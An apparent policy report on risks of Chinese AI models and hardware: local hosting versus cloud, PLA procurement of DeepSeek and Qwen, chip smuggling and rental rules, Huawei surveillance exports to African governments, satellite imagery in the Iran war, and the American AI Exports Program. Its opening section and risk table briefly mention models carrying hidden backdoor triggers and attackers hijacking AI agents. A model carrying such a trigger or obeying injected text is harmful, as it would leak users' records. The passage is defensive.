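A ministry that runs a model on its own machines avoids both governments' legal power over cloud providers. The model's weights can't send data anywhere, because only the software around them can open a connection. If the ministry keeps that software off the internet, even a model with a hidden trigger can't send the ministry's records abroad. But an AI agent that reads and sends email needs a connection, and an attacker could use it. Local hosting also doesn't change what the model learned in training, including censorship and bad programming habits.

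| Risk | Chinese app or API | Third-party cloud | Own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| China can demand the user's text from the provider | Yes | Only if the host is under Chinese jurisdiction | No |
| The United States can demand it from the provider | Usually not | Yes, if the host is under US jurisdiction | No |
| A provider can change the model or its answers unnoticed | Yes, the developer | Yes, the host | No |
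| Filters on the service censor answers | Yes | Only if the host adds them | Only if the user adds them |
| The model censors because of its training | Yes | Yes | Yes, though retraining can reduce it |
| The model writes insecure code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A hidden trigger, if one exists, changes its behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the user can cut off outside connections |
| Attackers hijack an agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent reads outside material |

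## Does the Chinese military use these models, and do chips abroad help it?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has asked suppliers for DeepSeek, Qwen and other commercial models by name. There is also fairly good evidence that Chinese labs have sought computing time abroad on American chips they can't legally buy at home. It is much harder to show that selling a Chinese model in Nairobi or Cairo makes the PLA stronger, because the PLA can download the same models whether or not foreigners use them.

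### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military technology. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, trace its origins to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to also produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a pillar of defence planning. Its main aim now is to bring civilian technology into the military. The PLA invites private companies and universities to bid for its contracts, partly because the state arms makers have struggled to develop AI.

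Remler argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political freedom to refuse when the party asks for help. For open-weight models, a refusal would make little difference, since the PLA can download the weights like anyone else. The duty to cooperate matters more for things only the company can provide, such as its engineers' time, unreleased models or records of what foreign users typed.

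In June 2026 the Pentagon updated its list of companies that it says support military-civil fusion. The list now includes Alibaba and Baidu, according to FDD's *Updated Pentagon List Targets China’s Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026). It also includes the carmaker BYD, so a company's inclusion is weak evidence that the Chinese military uses its language models. Alibaba has denied being a military company.

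### What procurement records can show

Outsiders study the PLA's use of AI mainly through its public requests for bids, its contract awards, and military researchers' patents and papers. The PLA publishes some surprisingly sensitive requests, probably because it wants to reach companies that have never sold to it.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has built the largest public collections of these records. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Units wanted software to find ships and submarines, make deepfakes, suggest targets and control more than 80 aircraft at once. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests the units were experimenting. None of the requests was for a major weapons system.

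McFaul, Bresnick and Chou looked at 2,857 contract awards from the same two years. The 2,090 with a published value totaled $535.5 million and averaged about $256,000. By comparison, China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year.

Requests show what military units wanted and awards show what they agreed to buy, but neither shows whether the products worked or whether soldiers use them, as Probasco and colleagues acknowledge. Patents are even weaker evidence, because an inventor can patent a system that nobody builds. The public record excludes classified purchases, so it could omit the PLA's most important systems. CSET's work is also hard to check, because the requests are no longer online and CSET withholds references to individual documents.

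Charles Sun, a policy analyst, concludes in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) that the number of contracts is a poor measure of what the PLA can do. For example, Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company with 266 employees, won some of the PLA's largest contracts for systems that use DeepSeek. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from military procurement for a year for submitting false bidding documents.

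### Which models has the PLA asked for?

Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year indicating use of DeepSeek models, and one mentioning Qwen. In February, weeks after R1's release, the state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour on combat-support missions.

Later notices name more companies. The examples below come from *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by CSET's McFaul and Bresnick, and from the November 2026 House committee report, as described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

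| Date of notice | What the PLA wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models for a military office network | GLM |
| March 2025 | A training range for cyber operations, including "intelligent attack" | DeepSeek and others |
| May 2025 | Chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |
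| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| May 2026 | Software and AI agents on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |

Much of this is office work that any large organisation might give to a language model. The cyber range is more worrying, although it is for practice. The House committees did not identify a live operation that used DeepSeek. They cite a notice of 10 July with the same wording as the one from March 2025, so both may concern the same project.

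The notices are also a tiny share of the PLA's purchasing. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of requests for DeepSeek over six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, or roughly 4.5 million over that period. Most of the other notices presumably have nothing to do with software, though.

### What do the companies say?

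DeepSeek, Alibaba, Norinco and the Chinese defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions about military use, and Huawei declined to comment on its chips. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The tenders can't prove that DeepSeek willingly provided support, because a contractor can install its published weights without contacting the company.

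The allegation against Zhipu, the maker of GLM, goes further because it concerns direct contact with the military. According to IANS, an annex to the House report describes several visits to Zhipu's Beijing headquarters by people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force, most recently in August 2026. The committees believe the bureau's work includes signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits point to a channel between the bureau and the company, but they do not say what the visitors discussed.

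Zhipu released GLM-5.3, a model that is good at hacking, that same August, so a cyber unit had an obvious reason to be interested. The visits could have been anything from a sales meeting to joint work on an attack tool. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee produced a classified annex and may know more than they have published.

Zhipu had ties to the state before this. Remler writes that it earns much of its revenue from state-owned enterprises and that its closeness to the government helped put it on the Entity List in January 2025. Zhipu said at the time that the listing had no factual basis.

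### How useful are the models in war?

Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would have needed 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim, and the comparison looks doubtful. In 48 hours, planners would have only about 17 seconds per scenario, far too little to assess one seriously.

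Chinese military experts disagree about DeepSeek's value. Cheung and Lau report that the research institute behind several Chinese fighter jets is among its supporters. But specialists at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small unmanned vehicles. They think V3 suits them better, though it reasons less well and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively.

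Remler expects language models to help first with slower work away from the fighting, such as sorting intelligence, planning supplies and choosing targets. The models use too much power for most weapons, respond too slowly, and work poorly with jamming and damaged sensors. Smaller versions could overcome some of these limits.

The clearest evidence that a language model can matter in war comes from the US military. Remler cites reports that Anthropic's Claude helped with targeting in Iran in 2026, when the US military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Nothing comparable has been published about the PLA, but it has not fought a war in which outsiders could have seen such use.

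The PLA can get models without relying on Chinese labs. In 2024 researchers linked to its Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a military chatbot built on Meta's Llama. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta could not enforce this on downloaded copies. Some of the Chinese models may also contain American technology. The May 2025 notice was for chips to run "DeepSeek-70B", which is probably the version of R1 that DeepSeek made by retraining a Llama model.

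Chinese labs now publish stronger open models than American companies do, so the Chinese military benefits from them. That benefit doesn't depend on whether anyone outside China downloads the models.

### Does the PLA need American chips?

McFaul and Bresnick argue that American chips help the PLA in two ways. The PLA tries to buy them for itself, and it uses models that commercial labs trained on them.

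CSET has found hundreds of PLA requests between 2023 and 2026 for advanced American-designed AI hardware. One laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Another unit asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer whose operator could also supply Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the past two years in which academics at military-linked universities cited the A100, compared with 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend. Some of the chips may have reached China before the 2022 export ban.

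Nvidia plays down this demand. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns. A spokesperson told Reuters that China has more than enough domestic chips for military purposes and that small quantities of second-hand Nvidia products do not enable anything new.

The requests contradict Huang's suggestion that the PLA would avoid American chips, but they don't show that the PLA depends on those chips. Many PLA notices require domestic technology, and Shanxi 100 Trust builds mainly on Huawei hardware. The quantities are also modest. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, and about 1,140 processor cores can deliver 10 million core hours in a year. Export controls could hardly stop a determined military from getting that much.

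Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which are harder to hide, so McFaul and Bresnick's second point is the stronger one. If commercial labs build the models that the PLA uses, slowing the labs also slows the PLA. However, controls aimed at the labs mostly affect civilian work. US policy has also been inconsistent, since the government opened a route for licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025.

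### Smuggled and rented chips

A Chinese lab that can't buy an American chip can have someone smuggle one into China, or rent one in another country and use it over the internet. Hess (2026) writes in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that American law did not generally restrict such rentals until November 2026.

The best-documented cases involve Moonshot, the maker of Kimi:

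| Place | What Moonshot allegedly did | Source and response |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Used Nvidia GB300 chips, probably for training | White House science adviser, July 2026; Moonshot did not comment |
| China | Agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips | Documents seen by Bloomberg; Moonshot disputes them |
| Europe | Looked for Nvidia chips to rent | Press report, November 2026 |
| Indonesia | Agreed a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips, then dropped it | Two sources quoted by The Information |

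The science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". According to Stan's *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Kratsios considered this a breach of export rules. Buying the servers would have broken the rules, but renting time on chips in Thailand may have been legal in July, which would explain why the Commerce Department later changed them. Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment, but Stan writes that Huang disagrees with the White House's account.

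The Chinese server deal described in Stan's *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (2026) would have been fairly small, covering 256 chips at eight per server. At an assumed $5 per chip per hour, $150 million would rent about 3,400 chips for a year. If the reports are right, foreign data centres offered Moonshot far more computing power than this one deal inside China.

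The Commerce Department's new rule took effect on 19 November. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule aims to stop companies getting around chip controls through "data centers in third countries" (BIS (2026)). A data centre, wherever it is located, now needs a licence to use advanced American chips if it provides "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

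The rule quickly had some effect. Moonshot abandoned the Indonesian deal in the week of the announcement, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

Third countries bear part of the burden. The Indonesian data centre lost a large customer, and the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because they might be diverted to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian one, which could add to some governments' existing worries about depending on the United States.

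### Does a sale in Nairobi or Cairo help the PLA?

Chinese exports could strengthen the PLA by earning money, collecting data, improving the technology or giving Chinese labs access to chips. Which of these applies depends on the product:

| Transaction | Money for a Chinese company | Foreign users' data | Engineering feedback | American chips for Chinese labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Nairobi start-up downloads Qwen | None | None | Only if it shares its work | None |
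| A Nairobi start-up pays for DeepSeek's API | A little | Goes to China | Some | None |
| Cairo buys a Huawei data centre | Probably tens of millions of dollars | Depends on who runs it | Some, on chips and software | None |
| A Thai data centre rents Nvidia chips to a Chinese lab | None, since the lab pays | None | None | Yes |

The evidence that these exports help fund the Chinese military is weak. Airbnb and DoorDash, both large users of Chinese models, told the House committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer. Hardware earns more, but at an assumed $20,000 each, the 2,008 chips in Huawei's Egyptian bid would bring in about $40 million, a small amount for a company with annual revenue above $100 billion. Many such sales could eventually pay for research that the PLA also uses, but the PLA's published AI contracts are so small that lack of money is probably not what limits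 it.

The Chinese military might obtain foreign users' data, a more serious possibility that nobody has documented. DeepSeek's API sends text to China, and Chinese law would let the intelligence services ask for it. A signals intelligence unit could be interested in a Kenyan official's questions about a border dispute, and could obtain them more easily if it had a channel to a lab. But the House committees' account of the visits to Zhipu does not mention user data, and good intelligence on Kenya would help China's diplomats more than its armed forces.

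Engineering feedback from users abroad could plausibly help the PLA, but any one country's contribution is probably tiny. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes a loop in which wide adoption improves the models, which leads to more adoption. The PLA would get the better models too. But users in China and the United States presumably supply far more feedback than those in Kenya, and a Ugandan developer who teaches Qwen to translate Acholi does little to help a Chinese drone unit. Feedback on Huawei's chips might matter more, because PLA contractors use the same hardware and its software is less mature than Nvidia's.

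The evidence is strongest on access to chips, but in most known cases the Chinese company was the customer rather than the seller. Moonshot, for example, was trying to buy computing power from Thailand and Indonesia. A Huawei data centre in Cairo would reduce China's own access to chips, since it would send scarce Ascend chips out of the country.

Exporting AI services could help Chinese companies gain access to advanced chips. A Chinese cloud company that serves customers in Malaysia has a legitimate reason to run a data centre there, and could fill it with Nvidia chips and let its researchers in China use the spare capacity. Stan reports that American officials have been examining whether companies shipped advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad through a loophole. The new rule covers the computing that such a subsidiary provides to its parent. It will be difficult to enforce because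 inspectors can count the chips in a building more easily than they can find out who is using them.

In Just Security, Remler argues that closing off China's access to foreign data centres and smuggled chips would slow the AI development that powers its military. That is a fair reason to control who rents chips in Bangkok or Jakarta, but a poor one for telling a start-up in Nairobi not to download Qwen.

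## Do exported Chinese systems serve foreign armies and police?

Police in Uganda have used cameras bought from Huawei to find and arrest people accused of protesting. The evidence that Chinese exports help foreign armies is weaker. The best evidence concerns a Chinese company that used AI to label satellite images of American forces and published them before and during the 2026 war with Iran. Foreign armies can also download Chinese language models, but there is little public evidence that they use them.

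### How a "safe city" system works

Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision and other Chinese companies sell police forces cameras, software and command centres, usually as a package called a "safe city" or "smart city". The cameras send video to the command centre, where software reads number plates and looks them up in a vehicle register. To recognise a face, the software turns the image into a list of numbers and compares it with lists made from photographs in a database. If two lists are similar enough, an officer gets an alert and can search stored video to see where else that person has been.

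The database largely determines whom police can identify with the system. A list of wanted suspects lets them find only those suspects, but a national identity register could let them name almost anyone in a crowd. Uganda already stores the photographs and fingerprints it collects for identity cards and SIM cards, according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

Even accurate software makes many mistakes at this scale. If 5,000 cameras each scanned 2,000 faces a day, and the software wrongly matched one face in 100,000, police would get 100 false alerts a day.

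Some "safe cities" don't include face recognition. In *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019), the Washington think tank CSIS found 73 Huawei agreements in 52 countries, counting any that included at least one security product, such as cameras, a command centre or social media monitoring. Huawei claimed 230 cities in 90 countries on its website at the time, according to BloombergQuint's *Huawei's Claims That It Makes Cities Safer Mostly Look Like Hype*. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because one agreement can cover a whole country.

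### Which governments have bought them?

Eleven African governments have spent at least $2 billion on these systems, according to a 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute. The countries are Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) gives the largest known totals as $470 million for Nigeria, $456 million for Mauritius and $219 million for Kenya. Mauritius's total is roughly $350 per resident, compared with about $2 in Nigeria.

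Nigeria bought 10,000 smart cameras, iAfrica reports, while Egypt has 6,000 and Algeria and Uganda have about 5,000 each. Chinese banks often lend governments the money, and the suppliers also provide training, maintenance and upgrades.

The spending figures are rough. The Institute of Development Studies (IDS) had no figures for two of the 11 countries and incomplete ones for the rest. Separate IDS research puts Zambia's spending above $250 million, which would place it ahead of Kenya, and gives similar totals for Ghana and Morocco, which the 2026 study did not cover.

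Besides its deals with SenseTime, Saudi Arabia has smart-city projects with Alibaba, Lee reports. The terms are often secret, so it is hard to tell which of these deals give the police new powers. Egypt's tender would go further than most city projects because its intended users include the military as well as the security services.

### Use against protesters and opponents

Uganda is the best-documented case because its police confirmed using Chinese equipment to make arrests. In 2019 the government bought $126 million of Huawei surveillance equipment. Kampala alone had 83 operating centres and 522 operators, according to *'Safe City' Tech Could Lead to Loss of Privacy*, an article in Africa Defense Forum, a US military magazine. After protests in November 2020, police said they had used Huawei technology to locate some of the 830 people they had arrested.

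Human Rights Watch also says the police used face and number-plate recognition, and it documented arbitrary arrests of alleged protesters in the same period. It is unclear how many of the 830 the police would have found without the cameras.

In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. If the report is accurate, Huawei took part in the surveillance as well as selling the technology. A Ugandan police spokesperson denied that the police had used the company's technology to monitor opposition figures, according to BusinessDay.

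The evidence from other countries is weaker. Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the IDS study, says in CIVICUS's *African Governments Are Using "smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent* (2026) that Zimbabwe also uses face recognition to suppress dissent. The study's press release says only that government critics in Zimbabwe fear this. In Mozambique, the researchers found cameras in places where the opposition is strong. That might be deliberate, but opposition parties often do well in cities, where police would want cameras anyway.

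CIVICUS also quotes Wakabi as saying that people stay away from protests because they expect the cameras to identify them. This could be the largest effect and the hardest to measure, because a government doesn't need to arrest people who are too afraid to protest.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2021), an American think tank, objects to blaming China for these abuses and argues that researchers should check, country by country, whether Chinese technology caused them. Evidence from Uganda partly supports this objection, because the government hired a Russian company to track every vehicle in the country in real time. Wakabi also says that none of the 11 countries has laws that adequately protect people from such surveillance, so police could abuse a German or American system too. But Huawei supplied the equipment that Ugandan police used in 2020, and Chinese loans help governments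 buy systems they might not otherwise afford.

### Do the cameras reduce crime?

Governments usually justify these systems as protection against crime and terrorism. The IDS researchers found no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced either in any of the 11 countries.

The best check on Huawei's claims comes from Kenya, where the company said that crime in the areas its system covered fell by 46 percent in 2015. CSIS found that police figures showed a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa, and that by 2017 Nairobi had more reported crime than before the installation. In another presentation, Huawei said its system had raised "citizen satisfaction" from 60.2 to 98.3 percent in a city it did not name.

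The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs (2023) likewise reports that crime rose in Nairobi neighbourhoods that had the technology. Adam Lane, an executive at Huawei Kenya, acknowledged that many factors play a part.

Lane has a point, because cameras can raise the number of crimes that police record, and police may install them where crime is already rising. A fair test would compare similar neighbourhoods with and without cameras over several years. The available figures discredit Huawei's claim of a 46 percent fall in crime, but they don't prove that the cameras are useless, because they don't make this comparison.

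### The world trade in facial recognition

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested statistically whether China sells surveillance technology mainly to repressive governments. They started with the sources behind a 2019 Carnegie report on AI surveillance, then searched the websites and news coverage of surveillance companies around the world. Software picked out possible sales and research assistants checked them. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136.

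The researchers limited most of their analysis to the 100 largest economies. Within that group, China had 238 deals with 83 countries and the United States had 211 with 57. To allow for China's general strength as an exporter, they compared these deals with trade in other advanced goods, such as robots. Relative to those goods, China was 47 percentage points more likely than other exporters to sell surveillance AI to a given country.

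They then divided the buyers into mature democracies and a second group of autocracies and weak democracies. The table shows the average number of deals per buying country.

| Seller | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All other countries | 14.2 | 5.5 |
| **Total** | **18.2** | **8.5** |

Relative to its other advanced exports, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent range of about 2 to 42 points. The United States showed no such tilt. Chinese aid did not explain the pattern. IBM, Microsoft and Google restricted their own sales, but that did not explain it either, because a weaker tilt existed before the first restriction, in 2018.

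Yet even autocracies and weak democracies made only about a quarter of their purchases from China, and nearly two-thirds from countries other than China and the United States. Germany was the second-largest seller of smart-city systems, with 124 deals to China's 158. The German company Bosch sold security equipment to China for the bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and an Israeli company sold investigation tools to Brazil's federal police. A government that couldn't buy from Huawei would have many other suppliers, though they might not offer credit on such easy terms.

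The study found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unusual unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest was associated with a rise of 7 to 10 percentage points in the chance of a purchase that year. The researchers found no such pattern in purchases from the United States or among mature democracies. This suggests that some governments buy the technology to control protest, but the result is only just statistically significant. The measure of unrest is also broad, counting events such as demands and investigations as well as protests and violence.

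It is harder to show that the purchases keep autocrats in power. Of the 21 non-democracies that bought the most Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the other 23. A gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. Beraja and colleagues themselves suggest that governments tightening control both buy surveillance technology and weaken elections, rather than one causing the other.

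The data also come largely from company announcements, so they miss secret contracts, and they count deals rather than cameras. *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries* cautions that sales figures don't show how a system is used, because the same system can help catch a thief or follow an opposition leader.

### Armed drones and claims of autonomy

Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest. That finding covers arms of all kinds, most of which presumably contain no AI.

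Drones are the military exports most likely to contain AI. China has sold armed Wing Loong or CH-series drones to the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Iraq and Nigeria, among others. These aircraft can fly a planned route by themselves, but a crew on the ground normally chooses the target and fires. UN investigators linked Wing Loong II drones to air strikes in Libya in 2019 and 2020. The drones carried Blue Arrow 7 missiles, which follow a laser that somebody has to point at the target, so the strikes are not evidence that AI chose whom to attack.

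The Chinese company Ziyan has advertised its small Blowfish A2 helicopter drone as able to carry out precision strikes autonomously, and the American researcher Gregory Allen wrote in 2019 that the UAE had bought it. Mark Esper, then the US defence secretary, warned that year that Chinese companies were selling drones advertised as capable of fully autonomous lethal strikes. He was describing advertisements, not an observed attack, and "autonomous" in an advertisement may mean only that the drone flies itself to a point a person has selected. Experts dispute the best-known report of a drone possibly hunting people on its own, which concerns a Turkish model, the Kargu-2, in Libya.

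### Satellite images in Yemen and Iran

In April 2025 the US State Department accused the Chinese company Chang Guang Satellite Technology of "directly supporting" Houthi attacks on American interests. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, had been attacking ships in the Red Sea since November 2023. Department spokesperson Tammy Bruce at first gave no details but later referred to satellite imagery, according to Al Arabiya's *US says China satellite company aiding attacks by Yemen's Houthis* (2025).

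Chang Guang called the accusation "entirely fabricated" and denied having any business with Iran or the Houthis, TRT World reports. China's foreign ministry replied that the country had played a positive role in easing tensions in the Red Sea. A legal bulletin from the US military's Indo-Pacific Command, INDOPACOM (2025), repeated the charge but cited the State Department's briefing, so it is not separate evidence. The accusation concerned images and did not mention AI.

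AI played a clearer part in the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. The Chinese company MizarVision uses software to find and label aircraft, ships and missile batteries in satellite photographs. On 20 February, eight days before the war began, it published many images of American deployments across the region, according to NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell*. One labelled image showed more than a dozen American aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, which Iran later struck. *China's high quality commercial satellites images upend the space-based intelligence balance* (Aris, 2026) reports that Aviation Week confirmed what the image showed.

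ABC News reported in April that American defence intelligence had concluded Iran was using MizarVision's images to choose targets. Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* explains that automatic labelling lets operators identify equipment in minutes instead of hours. The speed matters because aircraft move, and Iran already knew where the base was but not necessarily which parking areas were full that day.

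The accusation about MizarVision's images is stronger than the Houthi accusation because the images are public and anyone can check them. The claim that Iran used them still depends on American intelligence, and an image published before a strike doesn't prove that it guided the strike. MizarVision's own claims add little evidence. The company claims to have tracked American preparations for capturing Venezuela's president months in advance, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that it does not disclose its clients or data sources.

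In May the State Department imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies, accusing each of something different:

| Company | American accusation |
|---|---|
| MizarVision | Published images of American military activity |
| The Earth Eye | Provided satellite images to Iran |
| Chang Guang | Photographed American and allied bases in support of Iranian requests |

The first two descriptions come from the US State Department's *Disrupting Iran's Overseas Military Procurement Networks* and the third from VOA, the US government's broadcaster. The charges against The Earth Eye and Chang Guang are more serious because they describe a service for one side in a war. MizarVision published its images publicly and had bought some of them from Western satellite operators, according to China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties*. If that is right, MizarVision contributed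 the analysis rather than the photographs, and other companies with similar software could do the same.

### Why an army can simply download a model

Export controls on military goods try to prevent diversion, which is the use of a product by a user or for a purpose that the buyer did not declare. A company that buys Nvidia chips under licence, for example, has to name the user, and breaks the rules if it passes the chips to an army without permission. Nobody makes such a declaration before downloading Qwen, so an army can download it without misleading anyone.

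Licences do little to prevent military use of Chinese models. GLM-5.2's MIT licence allows it, and Moonshot's conditions for Kimi K3 are the same for military and civilian users. DeepSeek's original licence for V3 forbade military use, but the company released R1 a month later under the MIT licence. A ban would be hard to enforce anyway, as shown by the PLA-linked chatbot built on Meta's Llama despite Meta's ban on military use. China's draft export rules would also change little for foreign armies, since labs could still publish their weights.

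Nobody appears to have shown publicly that an army outside China uses DeepSeek or Qwen in its operations. Huawei's bid in Egypt comes closest, but it has not led to a known contract. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that armies aren't using the models, because they could run them offline and few publish their software needs as freely as the PLA has.

The first uses would probably be the same routine ones that are common in the PLA's notices, such as translation and paperwork. Even these can matter in a conflict, because a model that translates farming advice from Acholi can also translate intercepted messages, and its developer would have no way of knowing. If police abused a Huawei camera network, the company could refuse to provide the repairs and updates it needs, but Alibaba has no similar leverage over an army that has already downloaded Qwen.

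## Can Western countries compete by exporting their own AI?

American companies already supply the world with more AI chips, data centres and top-end models than Chinese companies do. They compete less well on price, on credit for poorer buyers and on letting buyers keep control of what they use. Since July 2025 the US government has been trying to help by promoting complete packages of American AI abroad, but it didn't choose the first packages until November 2026. Meanwhile, its export controls have made some buyers doubt they can rely on American AI.

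### How the American AI Exports Program works

President Trump created the programme with Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025. The Commerce Department was due to invite proposals by 21 October, according to *America's AI Exports Program*, a paper by the Washington think tank IFP that advised the department on the programme's design. The department invited them on 1 April 2026, more than five months late.

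Companies apply in consortia, each led by an American company. A consortium has to offer hardware and cloud services, data preparation, AI models, security, and applications for a field such as health or farming, but it doesn't need to have a buyer yet. American officials show foreign governments and companies a "menu" of the chosen packages. The officials promoting them include ambassadors and the department's trade officers, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*.

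The rules on American and Chinese content below come from the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). They apply to all "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China.

| Part of the package | American share | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and cloud | Normally at least 51 percent of the hardware's value | The consortium must disclose what they supply |
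| AI models | Owner at least 51 percent American; for open weights, an American company can instead install, adapt and support the model | No models from Chinese developers, even open-weight ones |
| Data, security and applications | No fixed share | Not allowed |

Chinese companies also can't join as members, subcontractors or local partners. The hardware test could be hard to pass for packages built around Nvidia's chips, because factories in Taiwan make most of them and the department counts value from manufacturing in the United States. But missing the 51 percent threshold doesn't automatically disqualify a package.

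Under the model rule, an American company could include an open-weight model from France but not Qwen. The rule is less clear about the many American models built from Chinese ones, because it depends on who "developed" the model, and both the American and the Chinese company could fit that description.

Allied companies can also take part in the programme. The Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* gives a German cybersecurity firm and a British cloud provider as examples. But a foreign company may supply a closed model, or the largest share of the hardware, only in a package for its own country. A Japanese company could therefore be the main hardware supplier in a package for Japan but not in one for Indonesia, which limits the programme's use as a joint Western offer.

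A chosen consortium can get introductions to foreign officials, faster review of its export licence applications and referrals to federal lenders. The department does not guarantee a licence or a loan, and it can still help American companies outside the chosen consortia. A company as large as Microsoft would probably lose little by not taking part.

### The first 33 packages

Companies had submitted 78 applications to the US AI Export Program by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). That was three times as many as officials had expected, and some officials warned that the Commerce and State departments had too few staff for their growing commercial work abroad, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

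The department's timetable called for the last decisions by around 19 September, but it announced the first 33 consortia on 16 November. By then it had renamed the programme American SI Exports, because a new executive order had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official language.

Nineteen companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, lead the 33 consortia, according to Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). Salesforce, a business software company, leads another. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes its package, which combines Salesforce's own cloud, data management by Informatica, and AI agents that run on models from Salesforce or other companies.

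Being on the list doesn't guarantee a contract, and in early December the list was less than three weeks old, too new to have much of a sales record. A second route was due to open on 30 November for companies that already have a particular foreign deal in mind. These companies need to offer only the layers that the deal requires.

It will be hard to tell whether the programme caused future sales. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it might have won its next foreign contract without help. Before the selection, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. CNAS (2025) had recommended spending public money only on exports that would not happen without it, above all in "swing markets" where companies invest too little.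 In its call for proposals, the department favours contested markets but lets consortia propose any country.

IFP suggests checking how soon promised data centres open, how much customers use them and whether cloud customers renew their contracts. These measures are better than announced investment, but they don't show what would have happened without the programme. The department could estimate that by comparing the chosen consortia with similar applicants it turned down.

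### Do the packages suit the buyers?

A ministry in Nairobi may want a service that answers farmers' questions in Swahili rather than a data centre. IFP warned that packages built around data centres would exclude many developing countries, and cited a 1-gigawatt centre that Microsoft and the UAE's G42 planned to build in Kenya. That project has reportedly stalled. Kenya's peak electricity demand in 2025 was only about 2.4 gigawatts. The new route for single deals should suit small buyers better, if companies think the deals are worth the paperwork.

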